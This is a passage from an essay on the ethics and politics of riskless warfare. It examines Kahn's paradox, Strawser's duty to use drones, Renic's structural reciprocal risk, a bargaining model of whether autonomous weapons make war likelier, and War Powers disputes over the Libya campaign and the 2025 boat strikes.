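But NATO pilots did face risk in Kosovo. They flew high because Yugoslav missiles could have killed them lower down, and the two who had to eject might easily have died. The absence of deaths shows how well the precautions worked against a real threat. An operator who steers an armed drone over Pakistan from a base in Nevada fits Ignatieff's description of war without risk much better, and philosophers soon turned to arguing about drones.

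### Kahn's paradox

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, gave the worry its most influential form in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most soldiers are not guilty of the war they fight in. Their governments sent them, and many had little choice.
2. So nobody may kill them as a punishment. Soldiers may kill each other because each endangers the other.
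3. If one side's soldiers face no danger, they cannot claim to be defending themselves, and their permission to kill lapses.
4. Their state may still have good reason to use force, for example to stop atrocities. But it must then act like a police force, which may pursue only people who have done wrong.

States naturally try to protect their soldiers, but the better they succeed, the weaker their right to kill becomes. *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (Simpson 2015) describes how moving from war to policing would change the rules for killing. An army at war may bomb an outpost of soldiers who pose no immediate threat, whereas police officers may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life and must otherwise arrest people and bring them to trial. Kahn added that policing needs different institutions to decide when to use force, because a force that acts for only one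 party to a dispute can hardly be called police.

He also predicted that a side that cannot reach its enemy's soldiers will attack civilians instead. Rich countries that insisted on the difference between soldiers and civilians would then sound self-serving to people who had no enemy soldiers within reach. Evidence of how weaker opponents have responded can test this prediction, which could be right even if the moral argument fails.

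Suppose a country uses armed drones and ground robots to defend itself against an unprovoked invasion, and their operators sit in bunkers that the invader cannot hit. The infantry advancing on a town are 19-year-old conscripts who would have gone to prison for refusing to come. On Kahn's premises, the operators seem to have no right to bomb the column, because the conscripts do not endanger them.

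That is hard to accept, because the conscripts do endanger the people in the town. A police marksman on a distant roof may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, even though the gunman cannot hurt the marksman. The third premise leaves out the danger a soldier may pose to people other than his attackers, and defending those people is as good a reason for killing as defending oneself.

Kahn could reply that policing allows this. The operators may fire on conscripts who are about to shell the town, but not on conscripts asleep in a camp ten kilometres away. Simpson attacks this reply with a very similar case, in which an aggressor's army has gathered in a camp near the border but has not yet attacked. Police may not blow up a building because everyone inside is planning murder. Under the same rules, the defender would have to wait for the assault or try to arrest the army, which would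 probably fight back. Either choice could easily kill more people than a strike on the camp. It would also put the defender's own soldiers back in danger, because they were safe only as long as they used their superior weapons.

Simpson saw that technology could weaken his objection. If armour and other enhancements made soldiers very hard to kill, he wrote, they could arrest people at little risk, and Kahn's demand for policing would become more plausible. Ground robots could have the same effect without enhancing anyone. A robot can approach a conscript's trench and order him to surrender, and if he shoots it, the side that sent it loses only a machine. Robots still could not arrest several thousand men in a camp, but they might be able to arrest the men in a single isolated position.

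Kaempf defends a version of Kahn's view that avoids some of these problems. He requires the two armies to endanger each other over the war as a whole, so a particular soldier can be safe when he fires. He thinks American wars since 1991 have come close to failing even this test, and cites an estimate that nearly 300 American soldiers who went to the Gulf War would have died had they stayed home, from causes such as traffic accidents and murder. He suggests that the United States could accept more risk, fight with non-lethal weapons, or turn to policing. He is not confident that the last two would work militarily, and he leaves open how much asymmetry is too much.

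Kaempf also claims that the law of war, like the ethics of war, permits killing only under mutual risk. The law's text gives this claim little support. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Lazar quotes, gives combatants "the right to participate directly in hostilities" whatever their cause, and does not require them to be in danger. Shared risk may help explain why states accepted equal rights for soldiers, but the law does not suspend those rights when one army becomes very safe.

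### Strawser's duty to use drones

In 2010 Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who later taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that armies are often obliged to use armed drones. His article "Moral Predators" relies on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in Olsthoorn). Under this principle, a person who orders a subordinate to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that respects the demands of justice, does not make the world worse and does not put the subordinate in potentially lethal danger. Such danger is allowed only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.

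Strawser also claims that drones protect their operators without making it harder for them to act justly. If this is true, a commander with a good goal must use the drone. He compares drones to the robots armies already use for bomb disposal. An officer who has such a robot but sends a soldier to defuse the bomb by hand for no good reason wrongs the soldier.

In the invasion case, Strawser holds that stopping the invasion is a good goal, so a commander who sends infantry to do what robots could do just as well wrongs the infantry. The invading conscripts have no claim to an even fight, because he relies on the revisionist view that soldiers on the unjust side have no right to kill those who justly resist them. If the defender does not owe the invaders a chance to kill its soldiers, it does the invaders no further wrong by moving those soldiers out of range.

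But his principle assumes that the mission is just and only compares ways of carrying it out, so it does not show that the defender may kill the conscripts at all. On Walzer's traditional view, the defender may kill them because they are dangerous, though he accepts, in a passage quoted by The Open University, that a soldier's "options may have been few". Revisionists have more trouble justifying the killing, because conscripts bear little responsibility for the war. They may have to say that killing a conscript is permissible because the alternative is to let him help conquer people who bear no responsibility at all.

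If the invader has the machines instead, Strawser's duty does not apply, because the invader's goal is not good. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) similarly suggests that an obligation to remove soldiers from danger might seem less compelling when they are following orders to achieve something unjust. But the invader's generals probably believe their cause is just, so they will read the principle as an instruction to build drones too.

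The duty to use drones also depends on how well they perform. Strawser limited it to cases in which using them does not significantly reduce what a soldier can do. In a 2012 article for the *Guardian*, quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral*, he said that drones can be morally preferable if they are more discriminate than less precise weapons that put their operators in greater danger. If a soldier at a checkpoint can calm a frightened driver whom a drone operator would shoot, the soldier can do something by accepting danger that the drone cannot, so the duty does not apply.

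This argument supports remote control much better than it supports autonomy. Strawser described drones as part of "a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors away from their foes, in a passage quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). *Remoteness and Reciprocal Risk* (Ohlin, 2016) extends that history to cyber-weapons and autonomous weapons. But Strawser treated autonomous weapons as a separate problem and was willing to grant that using them might be wrong. Remote control already keeps the operator safe, so his principle requires autonomy only where the alternative would put someone back in danger.

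### What troubles people about safe killing

Long before drones, soldiers felt uneasy about killing at no risk to themselves. In the First World War the poet Robert Graves had a German soldier in his sights, saw that the man was taking a bath, and could not bring himself to shoot. Olsthoorn notes that Walzer sympathised with such reluctance, while the political scientist Yvonne Chiu thinks it rests on a category mistake. In Chiu's view war tests competence, including the ability to stay out of the enemy's sight, and neither side is entitled to an equal chance.

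Still, the unease might point to a real moral problem that Kahn described badly. Simpson reports that Jai Galliott, in a 2012 reply to Strawser, found the problem in the decision to go to war. War has to be a last resort. A state with an enormous technological advantage can usually right the wrong it has suffered without full-scale combat, so when it goes to war it has often failed to exhaust the alternatives. Hall instead classes Galliott's objection as a proportionality objection. On both readings, the advantage matters because it gives the stronger side more options, and neither reading requires the stronger side's soldiers to be in danger.

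This objection mostly doesn't apply to the invasion case, because the enemy has already crossed the border and negotiation has presumably failed. But if the robots were good enough to destroy every bridge on the road to the town, or to disable the invaders' vehicles and wait for the men to walk home, the defender could stop the invasion without killing hundreds of conscripts, which a weaker army could not do. Simpson thinks McMahan's theory leads to a similar result, that even a just defender may not kill an aggressor whose threat has become negligible.

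Suzy Killmister was among the first philosophers to examine remote weapons, in 2008. Simpson credits her with helping to explain how technological superiority pushes weaker forces towards attacking civilians, as Kahn predicted. He also lists Uwe Steinhoff's *Killing Them Safely* (2013) among works that hold some version of the view that extreme asymmetry narrows the range of justified killing. If the defender's robots leave the invader no soldiers to attack, the invader may shell the town out of frustration. That would give the defender a reason for caution, but the invader would still be responsible for the shelling. The invader's conscripts could also escape the danger by going home, an option the townspeople don't have.

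The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou thought that drones had replaced combat with hunting. In *A Theory of the Drone* (2013), he argued that the law excuses soldiers for killing because it gives their enemies the same right. When only one side can kill, he thought, it is claiming a soldier's privileges for something more like execution. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's *Drone* (2015) opens with Chamayou's remark that the drone "upsets the available categories". Chamayou's description fits a man whom a drone follows for weeks through a village far from any battlefield, but it fits the conscripts badly, because they came to the defender's country in armed formation and remain dangerous to everyone in their path.

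In *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* (2013), Christian Enemark suggested that violence without mutual risk might not count as war, and that it undermines the soldier's professional virtue as someone who takes risks bravely. Olsthoorn replies that restraint, which an operator can show from a bunker, defines a good soldier better than courage does. He also cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain, who found that the crews of British Reaper drones may be more emotionally involved in an attack than the crew of a fast jet flying low over the same target. Operators can suffer psychological injuries as a result, but these do not restore the relationship Kahn had in mind, because the enemy does not inflict them in self-defence.

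Enemark's doubt about whether such violence is war is harder to apply to an invasion. One army trying to conquer a country while another force tries to stop it is a very clear example of war. If the defender's safety meant it was not war, the invader could not know which rules applied until it learned where the defender's operators were.

### Ordinary imbalance and structural one-sidedness

Renic (2020), in *Asymmetric Killing*, tries to separate the imbalance found in nearly every war from a more radical kind. Snipers and bomber crews, both controversial when they were new, also killed people who could not hit back, but they belonged to forces whose other members were in danger. A sniper's victim could not see him, but the victim's comrades might shell the sniper's trench that evening. Renic calls this structural reciprocal risk, meaning that each side as a whole endangers the other even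 when a particular soldier is safe at the moment he kills.

He thinks this explains why soldiers may attack a barracks or a supply convoy. Drivers asleep in their trucks threaten nobody, but they belong to an organisation that does. He argues that this structure is missing when a state fights only with drones and has no significant ground force, as the United States did in parts of Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. *Asymmetric Killing*, a summary from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where he worked, describes this as the near-complete absence of physical risk to one party across a whole conflict zone.

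Renic argues that three justifications for killing in war assume structural risk: Walzer's, the revisionists', and the contractarian one, which treats the rules as a bargain that limits war and that both sides have reason to accept. His argument seems strongest against contractarianism, because a side that can never hurt its opponent gains little by agreeing to be a lawful target. It looks weaker against the revisionists. They require the person under attack to share responsibility for an unjust threat, but that threat need not be mutual.

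In the invasion, the defender passes Renic's test if it also has infantry at the front, and the operator in the bunker is then like the sniper. If every defender is a machine and every operator is out of reach, the conscripts can still shell the town. If that danger to the town counts as structural risk, the defender may keep fighting. If only danger to the opposing armed force counts, as the term "reciprocal" suggests, then a country that got all its soldiers out of danger would find it harder to justify defending its civilians. That can't be right, so danger to civilians has to count.

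Once it does, however, the American drone strikes are harder to condemn on this ground alone. Paul Vicars, reviewing the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, points out that the Obama administration defended its strikes by saying that particular individuals posed a direct and significant threat to Americans. Whether the strikes were justified then depends on whether those people did pose such a threat. Vicars thinks this kind of violence is better described as international policing, and that it does not make the rules of war incoherent. He is defending drone operators against their critics, yet he uses the same label as Kahn. If the label is right, the operators need far better evidence against each person than soldiers need against an enemy in uniform.

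Vicars also rejects Renic's suggestion that one-sided violence pushes the weaker side towards civilian targets. Groups such as al-Qaeda were already attacking civilians, he writes, which is why the United States sent drones after them. Exposing soldiers to their attacks would not obviously have changed their methods.

### When the invader stops being dangerous

If risk itself creates the right to kill, the defender in the invasion case could acquire that right by moving its operators into a trench at the front. The conscripts would be as frightened, as responsible for the war and as dangerous to the town as before. It is hard to see how endangering the operators could make it permissible to kill the conscripts. Kahn's argument depends on the claim that it could, which is a strong reason to reject the argument in its original form.

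The justice of the cause makes a much bigger difference to the verdict. Suppose the invader has the machines, and conscripts are defending the town. The law still gives both sides the same rights. Walzer's view does too, as long as each side endangers the other. For McMahan and Strawser, it is wrong for the invader to kill any of the defenders, and it would be just as wrong if the invader's own soldiers were in mortal danger. Kahn would also forbid the killing, but for the odd reason that the invader is too safe. His proposed alternative, policing, is no better, because, as Simpson observes, an aggressor has no right to police the people it has attacked.

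If the conscripts have orders to hurt nobody unless the town resists, the townspeople could surrender and keep their lives, but they would lose their government and perhaps their freedom. David Rodin used this sort of "bloodless invasion" in *War and Self-Defense* (2002) to question whether national defence is simply individual self-defence on a larger scale. Anyone who thinks the defender may still kill the invaders is relying on the value of political independence, and that reasoning applies wherever the defender's operators are.

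The operators' safety does count in one version of the case. The robots have destroyed the conscripts' artillery and cut the road behind them. Several hundred conscripts are sitting in a field with rifles, too far away to hit anyone in the town. They have not surrendered, so the law of war still allows the defender to kill them. An infantry company facing them might have good reason to attack, because the conscripts could be shooting at it by nightfall. The operators don't have that reason. They can keep watching, drop leaflets and send a robot to collect the rifles, and if this goes wrong they will lose some equipment.

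The moral principle of necessity requires the least harmful means that will work, so the operators should wait. Because they are safe, they lose one of the usual excuses for killing men who may be about to surrender, though they keep the right to stop an attack. How long they must wait depends on what else the drones are needed for and how likely the men are to break out. They must also keep watching, because if they send autonomous weapons to strike any armed person in the field, they may not notice when the conscripts put down their rifles.

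## The claim that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, 2007 to 2026

Operators who are out of reach can safely wait before they kill men who may be about to surrender. The worry behind the threshold argument is that their government can also send its machines into more wars, because none of its soldiers will die.

The philosophical debate about autonomous weapons began with a different question, when Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asked who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. A year later, the roboticist Noel Sharkey called the "body-bag count" one of the greatest inhibitors of military action, and the philosopher Peter Asaro explained how a government might get around it. Blanchard and Taddeo's *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (2022) quotes both. Asaro wrote that a democratic government that wants a war has to persuade its citizens,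 and that its estimate of how many of them will die is central to its case. Governments have therefore learned to choose safer ways of fighting and to invest in technology that lowers the risk further. He feared that robots would make it easier for leaders "to take an unwilling nation into war".

AI researchers took up the argument in public in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) grants that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the owner, but names a drawback, "thereby lowering the threshold for going to battle". Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the day after its launch, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). However, the letter makes the threshold argument in only one sentence. Its main case for a ban is that an arms race would make these weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov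 rifles, and that terrorists and dictators would get them.

The letter's definition of autonomous weapons excludes remotely piloted drones, although these keep their operators just as safe. Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, points out in his online post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that governments could respond to a ban by switching to remote control, with much the same effect on their willingness to fight. He is right that the threshold argument applies whenever soldiers are absent, whoever or whatever picks the targets. Autonomy adds to the problem mainly where jamming or a shortage of operators would otherwise force a government to send people or not fight.

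In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous weapons to lead to more wars even if they comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They argue that a government that attacked a much weaker country would face less anger at home, and that rivals of similar strength would find it easier to start small clashes, which might escalate. Better weapons would make both problems worse because they could replace more soldiers. Their argument is a prediction, since few countries had deployed most kinds of autonomous weapon when they wrote, and only in small numbers.

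### The weapon's fault or the leader's

Blanchard and Taddeo accept that all of this could happen, but they deny that the traditional conditions for a just war give good grounds for objecting to the weapons. They examine two of these conditions, last resort and proportionality.

A leader who attacks before trying the alternatives violates the condition of last resort whether he sends robots or infantry. Cheap weapons may tempt him, but the fault is his. This doesn't refute the threshold argument, because a treaty could still restrict the weapons to reduce the temptation, just as a shopkeeper closes his till to reduce the risk of theft. Blanchard and Taddeo also accept that technology can distort a leader's judgment about whether war is necessary. They write that in the 1990s the belief that casualties could be negligible became a belief that they should be, and they cite Walzer's view that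 this led to the kind of bombing NATO used in Kosovo.

Critics argue that machines reduce the harm of war, which makes more wars look proportionate and so makes war more common. Blanchard and Taddeo reply that nobody can do the necessary calculation. Predicting the harm of one war is hard, and this argument requires predicting the harm of a series of wars, each of which affects the next. They borrow a point from Walzer's reply to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who claimed that the kindest war is a quick one. One side may win sooner by breaking the rules, but if both sides break them, the war could be shorter or longer.

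They add that people on both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. A war fought with very accurate weapons can still do more harm than good. They also ask critics who fear a rush to war, "rush to what?", because they think autonomous weapons will change what war is. Comparing the number of wars before and after would then be misleading.

The difficulty of prediction is an equally strong objection to the promise that machines will save lives. The argument that the nature of war is changing is weaker, because we can count the dead without agreeing on what to call the violence.

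The argument also holds when stated more carefully. Proportionality includes harm to everyone, while Sharkey's complaint was that leaders care mainly about the deaths of their own soldiers. Machines could prevent nearly all of the deaths that a leader worries about, but only a small share of those relevant to proportionality. A war could then become much more attractive to a government while becoming hardly any easier to justify.

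### A bargaining model of war

Even if war becomes more attractive, it need not become more frequent, because governments can settle their disputes instead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses the example of two states that can split $100 by agreement or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If machines cut the cost of fighting to $2 each, war is worth $48 to each state, but both still prefer a 50–50 split. So lower costs narrow the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it.

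Fearon thinks rational governments fail to reach such deals mainly either because they have private information about their strength or determination, or because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. His model of the first problem shows what happens when one side expects to lose less by fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1 in total, and A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would do A harm worth *a*. It would do B harm worth between 0 and *b*, and A knows only that every amount in that range is equally likely. B cannot credibly tell A the amount, because a state that expected great harm would also claim to expect little. A takes a share *x* of the territory, and B either accepts this or fights.

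B gets 1 − *x* if it accepts and expects 0.4 minus its cost if it fights. It therefore fights if its cost is below *x* − 0.6, which happens with probability (*x* − 0.6)/*b*. A has to balance a larger share against a larger risk of war. Its expected result is:

*x* × (chance that B accepts) + (0.6 − *a*) × (chance that B fights)

This is highest when A demands 0.6 + (*b* − *a*)/2, which makes the risk of war (*b* − *a*)/(2*b*). These formulas apply when *a* is less than *b* and A's demand is at most 1. If *a* is at least *b*, A demands only 0.6, which B always accepts.

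If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, A's best demand is 0.70, which B accepts three times out of four. Otherwise there is a war, which is worth 0.40 to A. A gets 0.625 on average, slightly more than the 0.60 it could get without risking war. If machines cut A's cost, *a*, to 0.02, war is worth 0.58 to A, so A has much less reason to avoid provoking a war. Its best demand rises to 0.79, and the risk of war almost doubles.

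| Who has the machines | A's cost, *a* | B's highest cost, *b* | A's demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Only A | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Only B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0% |

The risk depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so it doesn't change when both costs fall tenfold. It rises if only A's cost falls and drops if only B's does. The model therefore supports the threshold argument when only the state making the demands has the machines. It doesn't support the fear that two equally equipped rivals will fight more often, unless they underestimate how far a small clash could escalate.

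Fearon measures the cost of war, *a*, relative to what is at stake. A state that cares little about the territory therefore has a high *a*, even if few of its soldiers would die. Such a state may be unwilling to risk war, but cheap machines could change that. This fits evidence from the 1990s that the American public worried most about casualties in operations where it thought little was at stake.

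The near-doubling also depends on soldiers' deaths accounting for nearly all of A's cost. If they account for half, and the rest is money, lost trade and damaged alliances, a tenfold fall in deaths cuts *a* only to 0.11 and raises the risk of war to about 36 percent. Bogosian notes that the machines also cost money. If they are expensive enough, a government might fight less often to avoid losing them.

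### What the model leaves out

Autonomous weapons could change who would win a war. If two states both know that one's chance of victory has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, that state demands another tenth of what is in dispute, and the risk of war stays the same. The risk rises when they disagree about the odds. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not convince Russia without giving away military advantages. Autonomous weapons could cause the same problem, because outsiders cannot judge their software by counting aircraft in satellite photographs. A country that falls behind might also attack early, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the lead later.

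The model also barely covers deterrence. B can only accept what A has taken or fight to reverse it, so the model leaves out anything B might do beforehand to discourage A. It omits what happens between the first shot and a full-scale war, when machines could help prevent escalation. Bogosian argues that a country can accept compensation for lost equipment, but not for lost soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

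Fearon's most important omission is the difference between leaders and citizens. He treats each state as a single actor that bears the losses and expense of its own wars. In a footnote, he sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while the population suffers the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. The threshold argument is largely about these leaders. If a president fears casualties only because voters might punish him, machines could remove most of his personal risk even when the war remains expensive for the country. Fearon's model cannot show how much voters punish or restrain leaders who use drones, so that has to be studied through polls, experiments and legislative votes.

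### Wars that settle less

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) applies similar reasoning to the fighting itself. Wars often end because both sides have learned who is likely to win and how much each is prepared to suffer. A government that risks its soldiers shows that it cares about the outcome. When it sends only machines, its opponent may suspect that it would give up if people started dying. Gartzke therefore expects automated conflict to be more frequent but less decisive.

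Suppose two countries fight with robot armies and one army is destroyed. The losing government can still reject the winner's terms and build more robots. Gartzke compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a long bombing campaign failed to make Saddam Hussein withdraw from Kuwait. If the dispute is important, the winner will have to threaten something the loser values more than its machines. That could be factories, but Gartzke thinks both sides would also be more tempted to attack civilians.

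Gartzke does not expect more fighting everywhere. He expects some weaker opponents to give in because they have no hope of winning, and states with machines to start using force in places that were previously not worth a soldier's life. He also argues that European empires ended partly because controlling a hostile population takes so many people, and that automated patrols could make occupation attractive again. This would be more serious than a few extra air strikes, but it is also more remote, because robots can carry ammunition to a trench but cannot yet do the work of governing a city.

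Gartzke acknowledges that nobody has fought a war without human combatants, so he has no direct examples to learn from. His argument is better at explaining why a war that risks few soldiers' lives might last a long time than at predicting how many such wars there will be.

### Would the argument also condemn body armour?

Body armour, medics and fast evacuation all reduce the number of soldiers killed in war. If it is wrong to save soldiers' lives because doing so makes war easier to start, armies should give up these protections too. Bogosian makes this reply to the threshold argument, as does Wood (2022) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, who credits Bradley Strawser with a forceful version. Bogosian calls the threshold argument "a little bit gross" because it would leave soldiers like him to die in the hope that their deaths will restrain politicians.

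In the bargaining model, armour that cut A's cost from 0.20 to 0.18 would raise the risk of war from 25 to 27.5 percent. Machines that cut it to 0.02 would add nine times as much risk, but they would also save A nine times as much. Critics who accept the armour but reject the machines therefore need a further reason to treat them differently.

Mueller's work on casualties suggests one way autonomous weapons could make war easier to start. In his equation for Vietnam, reducing total casualties from 100,000 to 90,000 raises public support by less than one percentage point. Reducing them from 1,000 to 100 raises it by almost 16 points, although this spares far fewer people. Machines that nearly eliminate casualties in a small war might therefore weaken political restraint much more than armour does in a large one. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Mueller's equation is unreliable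 when casualties are close to zero.

The reply is stronger as a moral argument. Sending a soldier into danger when a machine could do his job, only so that his death might restrain the government, treats him as a hostage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come close to recommending this. They want a meaningful human presence wherever autonomous weapons fight, partly so that aggressors still risk their own people's lives, and partly because people on the ground can witness and report crimes.

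Critics could instead let armies protect their soldiers and make war harder to start in other ways, such as requiring a vote in the legislature or a special tax for each war. Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war partly because they would have to pay for it. The body-armour reply refutes the principle that we should ban anything that makes war easier to start, but it doesn't show that saving soldiers' lives would justify the extra wars.

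### Sending machines to a country under attack

Wood also doubts that casualties restrain governments as much as critics think. The United States, he writes, could bomb the Bahamas, Barbados or Grenada into surrender without losing anyone, but the political, economic and moral consequences deter it. Grenada is a poor example, because the United States invaded it in 1983 and lost 19 soldiers there. Wood is still right that most wars a strong country could fight safely never happen. He also argues that Russia's losses in Ukraine would already have ended its invasion if casualties had any influence on its decisions. That goes too far, because Putin's reluctance to order a general mobilisation suggests that they have some influence.

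Wood then accepts part of the threshold argument, but argues that machines that make governments readier to fight could also make them readier to protect other people. At least 500,000 people died in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and the United States and the United Nations did little to stop it. Wood blames the weak response on the American deaths in Somalia the year before, and thinks autonomous weapons would have removed this political obstacle to intervening.

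It is less clear that they could have stopped the killing. Wood suggests that weapons aimed at people should attack only those who wear enemy combat dress, are visibly armed and are standing. Many of the killers in Rwanda were militiamen or neighbours in ordinary clothes, so a weapon that followed these rules would not have attacked them. Remotely controlled machines might have helped guard an escape route, but refugees would also have needed people on the ground to feed and shelter them.

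Wood's argument works better for Ukraine. NATO governments feared that fighting Russian troops directly would escalate the war, so they sent weapons instead. He thinks autonomous weapons would let them help almost as much as sending soldiers would. A Ukrainian soldier could fire an anti-tank missile roughly towards the enemy, and the missile would find a vehicle on its own. Other weapons could guard part of the front against tanks and aircraft, freeing soldiers to fight elsewhere, which matters when the invader has far more men.

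Russia could declare that supplying autonomous weapons is the same as sending troops. Wood replies that the usual definition of these weapons covers many fairly simple missiles and defensive guns, so such a rule could drag any arms exporter into a war, which few governments would want. But this also means that much of his argument applies to any useful weapon, autonomous or not.

He also suggests that a threatened country could place autonomous weapons 20 kilometres inside its border and announce that they will attack any military vehicle that reaches them, with no human override. An invader could no longer hope that the defender would back down. In Fearon's model, these weapons would lower the defender's costs, which reduces the risk of war. But the lack of an override is dangerous because the defender could not stop the weapons during a ceasefire. A supplier also cannot ensure that only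 victims of aggression get them. If an aggressor buys them too, the defender may lose most of the advantage.

### More wars with fewer deaths in each

Even if autonomous weapons make war more frequent, they could reduce total deaths. Suppose they multiply the number of wars by *m* and reduce the average deaths per war by a share *s*, counting soldiers and civilians on all sides. Total deaths rise if *m* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*). If each war kills half as many people, the number of wars has to more than double before total deaths rise. If each war kills 10 percent fewer people, total deaths rise once the number of wars grows by just over 11 percent.

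In an invented war between A and B, 1,000 of A's soldiers, 4,000 of B's soldiers and 5,000 civilians die. If machines save all of A's soldiers and nobody else, deaths fall only from 10,000 to 9,000. But in the bargaining model, the risk of war rises from 25 to 47.5 percent, so expected deaths per dispute rise from 2,500 to 4,275. If both sides have machines and no soldiers die, the risk stays at 25 percent and expected deaths fall to 1,250. That gain disappears if, as Gartzke fears, the two sides attack civilians instead and kill twice as many of them.

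The threshold argument is therefore most worrying when a war would have been one-sided even without autonomous weapons. An attacker that expects to lose very few soldiers can save very few by using them, so even a small increase in the number of wars outweighs the benefit. In Kosovo, for example, NATO lost nobody to enemy fire, so autonomous weapons could not have reduced that number.

Bogosian reached a similarly mixed result in a paper he wrote as an undergraduate. He assumed that half of all casualties are civilians, in which case robots increase total casualties only if replacing soldiers with machines removes more than a third of what governments count against going to war. He thought total casualties could rise or fall, with better results in wars of national security and worse ones in foreign interventions and peacekeeping.

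Both calculations leave out the people a war saves. An intervention that killed 10,000 people but prevented 500,000 murders would count only as 10,000 more deaths. If we count the lives it saved, such a war reduces total deaths, and so would machines that made governments more willing to fight it.

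## What voters and legislatures did when drones took the risk, 2011 to 2026

In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya from Muammar Gaddafi's army, and the United States led the first bombing. By June the American government was arguing that it could continue military operations without a vote in Congress, partly because so few Americans were in danger.

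### Bombing without "hostilities"

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without approval must report this to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days of the report unless Congress authorizes it. The president gets another 30 days only if he needs them to withdraw the troops safely, as Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes* explains. President Obama reported the Libya operation on 21 March 2011, so the 60 days ended on 20 May.

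On 15 June the White House (2011) told Congress that the Libya operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this view before a Senate committee two weeks later. In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) pointed out that the law never defines "hostilities" and based his argument on four features of the campaign. American forces were supporting a NATO mission with a UN mandate. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy. Without ground troops, the fighting was unlikely to escalate. The United States mostly supplied intelligence and refuelling, though it occasionally struck air defences and carried out Predator drone strikes.

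Koh argued that Congress in 1973 was worried mainly about the safety of American forces and about getting stuck in another Vietnam. He also cited a 1975 letter in which government lawyers defined hostilities as American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Under that definition, if nobody shoots back, a drone crew can bomb people for months without taking part in hostilities.

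The committee that drafted the House version of the law chose "hostilities" because it thought the word somewhat broader than "armed conflict". When a senator asked Koh whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya, he answered in *Questions for the Record* (2011) that they were, for the purposes of international law. It is hard to see how they could then not be in hostilities. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought the testimony struggled with this objection.

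A former State Department lawyer adds two more objections in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. One is that Congress passed the law partly in response to Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so it can hardly have meant to leave out air strikes. But the crews who flew over Cambodia faced some risk, so this doesn't show what Congress would have thought about drones. The stronger objection is that presidents of both parties had reported strikes with almost no risk to Americans as hostilities, including President Clinton's cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also rejected Koh's reading and approved a text stating that the Libya operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities.

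Presidents avoided the 60-day limit before drones, too. Koh listed cases in which they had refused to apply it even though Americans were dying, including Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and Somalia in 1993. Because American forces were safe, Obama's lawyers had a better argument for avoiding the limit than earlier presidents had.

American public support for the Libya operation fell in 2011, although no American had died in combat. Gallup found 47 percent in favour in March and 39 percent in June. On 24 June the House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation, by 295 votes to 123, but also refused to cut off most of its funding, by 238 to 180. Obama continued the operation until Gaddafi's death in October.

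### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom President Trump accused of smuggling drugs. More strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific. By 3 November, when the 60 days ended, the strikes had killed 64 people, according to Roll Call's *WH* (2025).

As the deadline approached, the Justice Department told a few members of Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* that the law, even at its broadest, applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews were too far from those ships to endanger anyone aboard them.

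Koh had said that his conclusion might have been different if any of the four features had been missing in Libya. Several were missing here, since the United States was not supporting an alliance, had no UN mandate, and did the killing with its own forces. The official's case depended almost entirely on the safety of American forces. If that is enough, a president can kill any number of people for any length of time without asking Congress, as long as those people cannot hit back. The threshold argument is usually about public opinion, but on this reading of the law, weapons that protect soldiers also remove a legal obstacle to using force.

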